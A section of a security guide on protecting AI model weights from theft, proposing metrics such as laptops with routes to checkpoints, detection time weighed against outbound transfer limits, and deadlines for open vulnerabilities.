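### Measures worth tracking

The number of routes to the weights is easy to compute but can be misleading. In the example facility, losing the build runner lowered the count, but the laptop could still reach everything. It is more useful to count the employee laptops that have any route to a valuable checkpoint, including routes that use stored credentials. If that number falls from 400 in January to 30 in June, an attacker has fewer employees worth targeting.

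Time to detection should be compared with the outbound limit:

time to detect + time to remove the attacker < size of the weights / outbound rate

At 10 Mb/s, an intruder would need 4.6 days to transfer the 500 GB rounded copy of the checkpoint out of the network. The organization in CISA's 2024 report took a week after the warning just to declare an incident. If a company's exercises show that it takes 30 days to find and remove an intruder, its outbound transfer limit has to stay below about 1.5 Mb/s.

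A company should also record how long known problems stay open. CISA's team got in through a server whose flaw the organization had already found, and Batfish's users often postpone repairs. Each problem that opens a route to the weights could have a named owner and a deadline, and only someone who would be held responsible if the weights were stolen should be able to extend that deadline.
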